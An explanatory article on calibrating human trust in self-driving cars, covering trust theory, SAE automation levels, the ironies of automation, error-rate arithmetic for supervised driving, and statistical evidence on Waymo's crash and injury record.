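# Calibrating trust in autonomous vehicles

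## What trust in a self-driving car is, and why misplaced trust causes injury

In an autonomous, or self-driving, vehicle, hardware and software do some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating, and watching the road for anything that calls for a response. Some of these vehicles need a person to watch the road at every moment, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People decide how much to depend on either kind largely by how much they trust it, and few understand how it works. Trust calibration means matching that trust to what the vehicle can do, rather than making it as high as possible. A driver who trusts the car too much looks away from a road it cannot handle alone, while a person who trusts it too little may turn down a ride that would have been safer than driving.

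### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that drew on research into trust between people and trust in machines such as autopilots and plant controllers. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. In a car, the goal is to arrive unhurt, and the uncertainty might be whether the car will react to a stopped lorry ahead. The individual is vulnerable to physical injury, and *Driver Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Stocker, 2022) points out that this separates cars from most of the information systems that trust researchers had studied.

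Reliance is what a person does, such as taking their eyes off the road or stepping in front of the car. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust affects action only indirectly. Beliefs about the car shape the person's attitude of trust, that attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. A driver may trust the motorway feature and still steer by hand because the exit is 500 metres away. Another driver, tired and unsure of her own driving, may switch on a feature she half distrusts. Someone who sees a driver looking at a phone has observed reliance and can only infer trust.

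A vehicle's trustworthiness is its actual capability, which varies with the situation. The same car may hold its lane on a dry motorway at noon and lose the markings in heavy rain at dusk. Trust is calibrated when it varies with capability, as when a driver uses the lane-keeping feature at noon while watching the road and switches it off when the rain starts. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, as when a driver answers messages while the car steers into roadworks it cannot interpret. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of capability, as when a tired person refuses a driverless taxi and drives home in a district where the taxi would have been safer.

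A person's trust can be about right on average and still be wrong when it matters, so Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the car's capability changes. A driver's trust has poor resolution if it drops only a little in snow, even though the car has lost most of its ability to detect the lane. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust has high specificity trusts the car to keep its distance from moving traffic but not to stop for a stationary obstacle, if that is how the car performs.

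### What the person must do at each level

How much a person should trust a self-driving car depends heavily on which jobs the car leaves to them. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels of automation by how these jobs are divided between car and person. The table condenses SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with examples from its public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

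| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2, driver assistance | Steers and controls speed together | Supervise at all times and correct the system | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
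| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Take over when the system asks, or when the vehicle has an evident fault | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4, driverless operation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and stops safely by itself when it cannot go on | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Nothing | A driverless taxi without limits of place or weather |

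(SAE International's own name for Level 2 is "partial driving automation"; "driver assistance" is the more familiar term.)

The person's duties change most between Level 2 and Level 3. According to the SAE International chart, "you are driving" up to Level 2, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but from Level 3 upwards you are not, even in the driver's seat. Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because both kinds of car may prompt the person to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes them by the reason for the prompt. At Level 3 the person may have to drive to keep the trip safe, while at Level 4 they may have to drive only to reach the destination. If someone in a Level 4 car sleeps through the prompt at the end of a motorway, the car parks itself. Someone who does the same in a Level 3 car has failed to respond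 to a takeover request. Some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves in limited circumstances, but the standard does not require them to.

Two points in the standard make the levels hard for drivers to learn from experience. The level describes how the manufacturer has divided the work between driver and car, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine the level by observation. From the driver's seat, a Level 2 car that completes a commute without a correction looks just like a Level 4 car. The level also applies to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one person can be supervisor, standby and passenger within the same trip.

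A full description of a feature also includes its operating domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. The domain can be as narrow as a single military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 3 and Level 4 systems monitor the limits of their domain and do not operate outside it. SAE International does not require this at Level 2, where the driver judges whether the feature suits the road. Even inside its domain, a Level 2 system cannot recognise every event, so the driver must supervise it constantly.

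Misplaced trust does different harm at different levels of automation. Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that overtrust is the serious danger at the lower levels, while the main risk at the higher levels is undertrust, which has milder consequences. Their argument is persuasive for passengers at the higher levels, who have no driving duties to neglect, but less so for everyone else on the street. A pedestrian who steps out because he assumes a driverless taxi has detected him can overtrust it as badly as any driver, and Walker and colleagues (2024), in the editorial *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, single out pedestrians as a crucial group.

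### How trust forms

A person's trust in a self-driving car begins before they get in. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments with many kinds of automated system and divided the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the driver's state and surroundings at a particular moment, such as when overtaking in fog. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and their own experience with it.

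Walker and colleagues found the boundary between situational and learned trust too blurred, because each event on the road affects the driver's general attitude. They therefore rearranged the layers into a cycle with a clear before and after. For example, a driver who has just bought a car with a Level 2 motorway feature has seen videos of it and talked to a neighbour who owns one. This information and her own temperament shape her mental model, which is her working idea of what the feature can and cannot do. The model gives her expectations, which set her initial level of trust. On the first drive, that trust influences whether she relies on the feature in a given situation, such as a long bend. If she does, she sees how the car behaves, judges whether relying on it was the right decision, and revises her mental model. The revised model sets her trust for the next bend.

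A new owner's early trust in her car depends heavily on what other people have told her. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (how the automation has behaved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A new owner has no record of the car's performance, but she may have been told its purpose very clearly, so her trust can be high from the start.

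In this cycle, Walker and colleagues measure experience by the number of different situations in which a driver has seen the car perform, rather than by distance or hours. Someone who has covered thousands of kilometres of gentle motorway curves remains a beginner, because their mental model of the car rests on one kind of road. Drivers also tend to forget limits they never encounter, as Beggiato and colleagues found in 2015 among drivers new to adaptive cruise control. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what a driver perceives as one situation, or when two situations are alike enough for a lesson from one to apply to the other. Their framework combines earlier models and includes an illustration, but they did not test it as a whole.

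### Why driving is a hard setting for this learning

The cycle corrects trust only if drivers sometimes see the car fail and survive the failure. Many of the experiments behind the theory met this condition because participants ran simplified versions of real systems, such as a simulated pasteurisation plant, and encountered faults during the sessions. Lee and See report that trust in those settings fell after a fault and recovered over time if the fault went away.

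Dangerous failures are rare on the road, especially in better cars, so drivers learn little from ordinary trips except that watching was unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 2 feature makes random errors that would cause a crash if the driver did not step in, averaging one every 20,000 kilometres. About 61% of drivers who cover 10,000 kilometres a year with the feature on will see no such error in a given year. If the feature were a hundred times better, 99.5% would see none. Most owners of either car would therefore have a year without errors, and could learn little from it about which car they had. Yet 100,000 owners of the worse car would together face about 50,000 of these errors that year, each requiring an attentive driver to prevent a crash.

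Once drivers act on that lesson, they have fewer chances to unlearn it. Lee and See explain that people check highly trusted automation less often, so they don't notice occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. In laboratory studies they review, people who only monitored the automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed more. This held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. Walker and colleagues note that a person absorbed in a film or a phone does not see how the car is driving, and so gathers no evidence for adjusting their trust.

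A driver who trusts a car too much may not survive the first failure that reveals the mistake, whereas a plant operator who misjudges a controller in an experiment loses some output and tries again. Stocker (2022) gives the example of a system that switches off in a tight curve, so that the car drifts from its line and the driver has little time to recover. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 30 metres a second. Stocker also cites studies of fatal crashes in which inattentive drivers had placed too much trust in imperfect systems.

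Undertrust can cause injury when people forgo safer rides, and also when they take the wheel, which is not always the cautious choice. Walker and colleagues' 2024 editorial summarises a study in which a simulated cyberattack made the car's screens fail during conditionally automated driving. People responded by taking control, and their manual driving afterwards was worse.

Other people on the road bear part of the risk without any say in it. Lee and See note that trust matters when people willingly make themselves vulnerable by handing a task to someone or something else. The owner does this by switching on the self-driving feature, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to it and may not even know the feature is on. Her safety depends on how well the owner's trust matches the car's abilities, and she cannot correct a mismatch.

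### The harder task that automation leaves behind

Improving a car's automation can make things worse if the driver's mistakes still matter, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck, and her central claim was that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

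Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers also ask the operator to judge whether the automation is doing the job properly, even though they installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

Taking over is even harder. Manual skill fades without practice, and the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds.

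Level 2 fits this pattern closely. The car takes over steering and speed, which give a driver reason to keep looking at the road, and the driver must still spot the rare event that the system misses. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road but must still be ready to take over. Traffic gives a driver more to look at than a steady dial does, so the half-hour figure does not carry over directly. In other respects, drivers are worse off than Bainbridge's operators, who could call supervisors and whose employers could train them on simulators. She thought that the most successful systems might call for the greatest investment in training because they rarely need a person to step in. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) reviewed three fields that depend on critical technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable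 but the ironies remained.

Bainbridge argued that if failures can develop within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote that nobody should build the system. Applied to cars, her rule would permit Level 2 only where an attentive driver has time to catch the system's errors and can realistically stay attentive.

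## Deciding how much reliance is justified

How much someone should rely on a self-driving vehicle depends on what they need from it, what they can see of its performance, and what happens if they are wrong.

| Who | Relies on the vehicle to | Can observe | Cost of relying too much | Cost of relying too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Steer and control speed between corrections | The road and the car's movements, but not what the sensors have missed until the car acts on it | A crash, and possibly the blame for it | Losing whatever help the feature gives |
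| Fallback driver (Level 3) | Drive unsupervised and give enough warning before handing back | The takeover request, and the road only after looking up | A crash in the seconds after a request | Watching the road for nothing, or taking over and driving worse than the car |
| Passenger (Level 4) | Complete the trip safely | The car's movements and its screen | Injury, with no means of preventing it | A more dangerous trip by other means |
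| Pedestrian | Detect them and give way | The car's speed and position, with no driver's face to read | Death or serious injury | A wait at the kerb |
| Emergency crew | Keep clear of the scene, or move when told | Where the car is and whether it is moving | A blocked fire engine, a delayed patient, an injured responder | Time spent guarding a car that would have kept clear |
| Regulator | Drive safely across a whole fleet | Crash reports, and mileage if the company supplies it | The same fault repeated in thousands of cars | More deaths under human drivers while a safer service waits for permission |

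*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that other people may hold a supervising driver accountable for failures she does not fully understand.

Regulators know surprisingly little about the fleet they oversee. American rules oblige companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile. Smith (2026) suggests in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that regulators use a company's trustworthiness as a proxy for the safety of its cars, since proving safety directly takes millions of miles. He gives the example of Cruise, a former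 robotaxi operator, which in 2023 showed regulators a video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian without mentioning that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators can use this proxy to identify companies whose data they should not believe, but an honest company's cars may still be unsafe.

### How often car and driver fail together

A supervising driver is there to catch the car's errors, so what matters is how often an error gets past both of them. Let *e* be the number of errors per mile that would cause harm if nobody stepped in, and let *m* be the share of those errors that the driver misses. The rate of uncaught errors is then

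*u* = *e* × *m*

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat a test car and its human supervisor as one system and include this product in the system's failure rate.

Some invented figures show why the product of the car's error rate and the driver's miss rate matters. Suppose a car errs once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 error in 1,000. Over a million miles, the car errs 1,000 times and the driver misses one of those errors. An update then reduces the car's errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 1 in 20. Over a million miles, the car now errs 100 times and the driver misses five of those errors, five times as many as before the update.

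They break even when the driver's missed share grows by the same factor as the car's error rate shrinks:

*m*(new) / *m*(old) = *e*(old) / *e*(new)

If the car makes a tenth as many errors as before, the driver can miss up to 1 in 100 of them before the car and driver together become less safe than they were. If she misses 1 in 20, the car must err no more than once every 50,000 miles to keep them as safe as before. When the improvement is small, they become safer only if a 1% fall in the car's error rate raises the share of errors she misses by less than about 1%.

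The damage is limited because a driver who has stopped watching altogether already misses every error (*m* = 1). From then on, any improvement in the car reduces uncaught errors proportionally. In this example, a car with a wholly inattentive driver has the same rate of uncaught errors as the original combination when it errs only once every million miles. Before the car reaches that level, it may err rarely enough that drivers stop watching, even though their supervision is still necessary. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervisors find it harder to assure safety as the automation matures.

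One response is to deliberately use less reliable automation because it keeps people more engaged. Knowledge at Wharton's *when better ai makes oversight harder*, which deals with AI in organisations, lists this among the options. In a car, it is a poor trade-off. The driver of a car that makes an error every 1,000 miles has to correct about 1,000 errors over a million miles, instead of 100 in the more reliable car. If she misses more than 1 in 200, the advantage of keeping her engaged disappears.

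To be justified, reliance must also be safer than driving unaided. If the same driver would make a comparable error every 500,000 miles on her own, the original car halves her error rate and the improved car multiplies it by two and a half. She would therefore be justified in using the original car but not the improved one, unless she could stay attentive while using it.

The calculation ignores severity, counting a scraped kerb and a collision with a lorry as one error each. It also treats every error as either caught or missed, but a driver can notice an error in time and still respond badly, so *m* has to include late and botched corrections. It omits the errors that drivers add, for instance by braking hard when the car was driving correctly. The product is exact only if *m* is the share of this car's actual errors that the driver misses. An estimate of *m* from an easy test can be far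 too low, since the low sun that blinds a camera to a stopped lorry may dazzle the driver too. Both *e* and *m* can change within weeks, as companies update software and drivers get used to the car.

For a Level 4 passenger, *m* is effectively 1. Remote staff may help a car that is stuck, but the passenger catches no errors, so the service has to be safe enough without her help.

### What refusing a safer car costs

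Refusing a vehicle that is safer than the driver it would replace also leads to deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers in a district have one serious crash per million miles and driverless taxis have one per five million. For every 100 million miles that people drive themselves because they distrust the taxis, there would be 100 serious crashes instead of 20.

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues that people die because we judge autonomous vehicles more harshly than human drivers, which slows their adoption. In the United States, about 115 people die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and Waymo's own figures show that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin attributes much of the resistance to psychology. Nearly all drivers think they are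 better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves, and they forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, people shared videos of Waymos stalled at junctions. The company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and nobody was hurt. A month later, Slotkin noticed the same bias in himself when his Waymo stopped behind a dumpster and he could not shake the feeling that it was broken.

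The main reply is that nobody can infer much about a particular situation from an average. In the IIHS study, which used data from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but only 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that a car's past record may not predict how it will drive after a software update. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, object that robotaxis have driven into floodwater and passed stopped school buses, which a low collision rate does not excuse. Slotkin concedes some of this and reports that Waymo suspended motorway driving in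 June 2026 after several cars entered stretches that were closed for construction.

This reply limits Slotkin's argument but does not defeat it. A passenger who knows nothing unusual about her trip has no better estimate than the average for that city and type of road. If she knows that the underpass on her route has flooded, the average does not reflect this, and she may sensibly wait. A regulator can break the average down further, by road, weather and software version, and can allow driverless cars on city streets but not on motorways. Slotkin's argument is therefore strongest for the places and conditions where a company has a long record, and is a weak reason for confidence in driverless cars generally.

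Slotkin's argument also depends on what the taxi replaces. A ride that keeps a tired driver off the road probably saves lives, but one that replaces a bus journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, may add risk. Zipper expects robotaxis to increase driving, so deaths per mile could fall without a fall in deaths per person. Other measures can also reduce road deaths. Slotkin describes how Helsinki went a full year without one after lowering speed limits over decades.

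### Whether to aim at trust or at reliance

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about what to change. Some want to raise trust, others want to calibrate it, and a growing number of researchers would rather change people's behavior than their attitudes.

Slotkin mostly sides with those who want to raise trust, since he wants to help people feel as safe as the data show they are. Where the data cover the situation, this is calibration. But a campaign for trust in "self-driving cars" will also reach owners of Level 2 cars, who must keep watching the road. Yoshida and Koopman criticise the industry for assuming that familiarity and education will remove any remaining hesitation. They want companies to explain why each incident happened, say what they are changing, and publish their progress. Trust would then rise if the fixes worked and fall if they did not, though anyone who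 only wanted to raise trust would have to count that fall as a failure.

The case for looking at behaviour comes largely from research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on advice appropriately, accepting it when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI for lawyers, measures appropriate reliance with two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In a Level 2 car, the equivalent rates are how often the driver leaves the car alone when it is driving properly and how often she corrects it when it errs. The second rate is 1 − *m*, so unlike a trust rating, it can be used directly to calculate uncaught errors.

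However, reliance on advice is an imperfect model for reliance on an autonomous vehicle. A lawyer can check one answer at a time, whereas a driver has to monitor a continuous stream of actions. On a mile without errors, an attentive driver and a sleeping one both appear to accept what the car does. Their behavior differs only when the car makes an error, which is rare, so anyone measuring a driver's reliance must also record whether she is watching. Improving reliance directly isn't easy either. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven report that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five report that one made it worse, and six report no explicit effect.

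Two papers from October 2026 test the choice of target in different ways. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, reviews research relevant to Level 3 cars with conversational software. Feng keeps appropriate reliance as the goal and values trust only as far as it helps explain and support such reliance, because trust, use, understanding and readiness to drive do not always occur together. In her example, a car approaching roadworks prompts the driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The reply may reflect confidence in the car, willingness to cooperate, or a real ability to take over.

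Extreme cases support her. A driver whose trust in a Level 3 car matches its abilities will still miss a takeover request if she has fallen asleep. A driver with far too much trust in a Level 2 car may supervise it well because an alarm sounds whenever he looks away. Calibrated trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safe reliance. The second driver's attitude still matters, because he is likely to supervise badly in a hire car without the alarm. Feng also suggests investigating whether good route advice makes a driver more willing to rely on the same system's driving, though her paper reports no experiment. If it does, a designer who ignores attitudes will find out only after drivers have begun to rely on the car too much.

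Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibrated trust as a goal for decisions made with AI in "small-world" problems, where people can list the possible situations and consequences, but reject it for "large-world" problems, where they cannot. They argue that calibration requires someone who can judge whether the AI was correct, a stable standard to judge it by, and a settled set of goals and options. They imagine a hiker in fog who follows an AI tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and injures her head. She can learn little about whether she decided well by asking whether she trusted the tool correctly.

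Lee and See's idea of specificity partly answers this objection, because the tool deserved the hiker's trust about distance but not about shelter. The objection also doesn't support replacing trust with reliance. Someone must still judge which advice was correct, and Benk and Sokol themselves note that researchers measure trust and reliance in largely the same way.

Their paper is not about cars, and how strongly its argument applies to them depends on the decision. Whether a car will brake for a stopped lorry is close to a small-world question, and the answer is known within seconds. Manufacturers define an operating domain to try to limit the car to problems of that kind, though Yoshida and Koopman argue that new rare situations will always turn up. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis faces a much larger world, which includes jobs and traffic as well as crashes. Slotkin accepts that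 safety data cannot address people's fears about jobs.

Benk and Sokol also observe that relying on an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty, and that people can instead adopt a rule in advance. A driver who always switches off lane centring at roadworks does not need to estimate how well it would work there. She loses its help at sites where it would have worked, but she avoids having to discover its limits while driving at speed.

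Appropriate reliance is a better target for vehicle designers than trust or understanding, because crashes follow from what people do. Trust and understanding still deserve attention because they influence behaviour and can give warning of misplaced reliance before a rare error exposes it. Appropriate reliance also differs by role. For a supervising driver it means catching errors, and for a pedestrian it may mean waiting until the car has visibly slowed. Even a passenger with no driving duties can rely too much on the vehicle. Henry Liu, an engineer whom Zipper interviewed, suspects that fewer people will wear seat belts in robotaxis because they mistakenly assume they will be fine without one.

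## Establishing how safely the vehicle drives

Whether someone relies on a car too much depends on how often the car errs, and in a driverless taxi nobody on board catches its errors. The most direct way to measure this is to divide the car's crashes by the miles it has driven. Injuries are common enough for this to work within a few million miles, but deaths are so rare that a fleet needs hundreds of millions. Even Waymo, which has far more driverless miles than its American rivals, has not yet driven enough to establish its rate of fatal crashes.

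### What mileage can prove

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate could still be well above zero, because a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and one death does not make another more likely, the probability of driving *n* miles without any is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*rn*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting exp(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3, and so

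*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million miles without a death, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 deaths per million miles. Any higher rate would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses an equivalent formula to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. At the American death rate it uses, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the answer is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The report concludes that no company could prove its cars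 safe by test-driving them before release.

The minimum distance has hardly changed in ten years. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the minimum about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the minimum to about 303 million miles, but one quarter is a poor predictor of the annual rate. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, a separate series, give 1.12 for the first half of 2026, or about 267 million miles.

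By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the required distance, but people have died in crashes involving those cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a Waymo with nobody aboard. A federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, covers a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 between a motorcycle and a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, should not be included because it happened after the mileage count ended and in a city that the count leaves out. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

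When deaths have occurred, the bound is higher and the distance longer. The table uses the same Poisson model as the formula above.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

With two deaths, Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the true rate could be twice the national one. Human drivers at the national rate would have about three deaths over the same distance, and the difference between two and three is not statistically significant. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace, it would need to drive for another year and a half without another death to rule out a rate above the national one.

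Comparison with the national rate also makes a single fleet look worse. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and divides by the miles of all vehicles. A fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving any of its cars, even those another driver caused. However, the national rate also covers rural roads and motorcycles, which Waymo's record does not, and this difference favors Waymo. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says it has too few miles for one.

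### Waymo's record on injuries

Injuries are common enough to support a firmer conclusion. Waymo's safety website compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last column of the table is calculated by applying a standard Poisson interval to Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as exact.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
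|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Serious and fatal crashes in the top row total three, so unless a police report is missing, Waymo has had two or three fatal crashes in these cities.

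Waymo uses police reports and traffic counts from the same counties, excluding motorways, to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which no good estimate of underreporting exists, so human drivers probably look safer on these measures than they are.

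In percentage terms, Waymo's advantage is largest in single-vehicle crashes, with 2 injury crashes against an expected 72, and almost as large in collisions at junctions, with 15 against 404. It is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* helps to explain this. It reviewed 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the preprint of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. This is evidence against the suspicion that Waymos provoke such collisions by driving hesitantly.

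### How well the comparison holds up

The correction for unreported injuries is the easiest assumption to test. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes drops from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if it had overstated the human injury rate more than fivefold.

Location makes a bigger difference. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of San Francisco streets its taxis use, but 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo says its San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than people do, whereas the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds there. The two results cover different years and different types of crash. The IIHS study also used the average human crash rate for the whole urbanised area, without giving extra weight to the dense districts where robotaxis are busiest. Waymo's weighting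 is reasonable because crowded streets have more crashes, but a reader who distrusts it has more reason to doubt the San Francisco figure than the national one. Across all four cities it studied, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's result.

Some critics would prefer a comparison with a better human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober passenger may reasonably ask whether the taxi drives better than she does. Waymo's simulations use a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the hazard, but the company says it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. As a rough test, if impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of all serious crashes, removing those crashes would halve the human rate, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 95% to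 about 90%. An insurance study by Swiss Re, done with Waymo, included a comparison with people driving recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

The record covers only some kinds of driving. It includes little or no driving in snow, and Waymo excludes motorways because it has driven too few miles on them. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

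Waymo also combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% in serious crashes and 82% in injury crashes up to March 2026, and its June figures are almost identical. These stable totals could hide a recent rise in crashes. If a fleet had 0.65 injury crashes per million miles for 220 million miles, and an update then doubled the rate for the next 51 million, the overall reduction would fall only from about 83% to about 80%. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable result, that researchers of earlier safety technology also pooled versions, and that it tests each new release separately. The pooled record therefore supports confidence in Waymo's engineering over several years, but not in its latest update. Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage by quarter, so outsiders can calculate the recent rate.

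The most common complaint about Waymo's safety figures is that the company's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons. One of these covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises it as finding 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Peer reviewers can check the method, but they do not usually audit the company's mileage records. An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* said the figures would be more credible from someone else, but that nobody else had taken on the work.

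The IIHS researchers have since done so in part. Three of them reviewed 977 separate incidents that companies had reported to the government and excluded about a quarter, such as scrapes in car parks. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous company name, and judged that only 22% met this test. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, which produced the headline reduction of 68%. The result depends on a subjective judgement, and if the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been about 36%. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they say that their method cannot keep up with growing fleets. Even so, they have no stake in Waymo and reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

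Citywide totals of traffic injuries and deaths cannot show much about how safely Waymo drives. In the areas and years that the IIHS researchers studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that a driverless Waymo drove, so even a fleet that never crashed would have made no visible difference to the totals. Streetsblog NYC (2026) relies on such totals when it objects that cities with Waymo have not become safer. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and its traffic deaths rose from 26 to 27. (Streetsblog NYC gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but its own numbers give 0.4%.) The objection does count against the claim that robotaxis have already made a city's streets safer.

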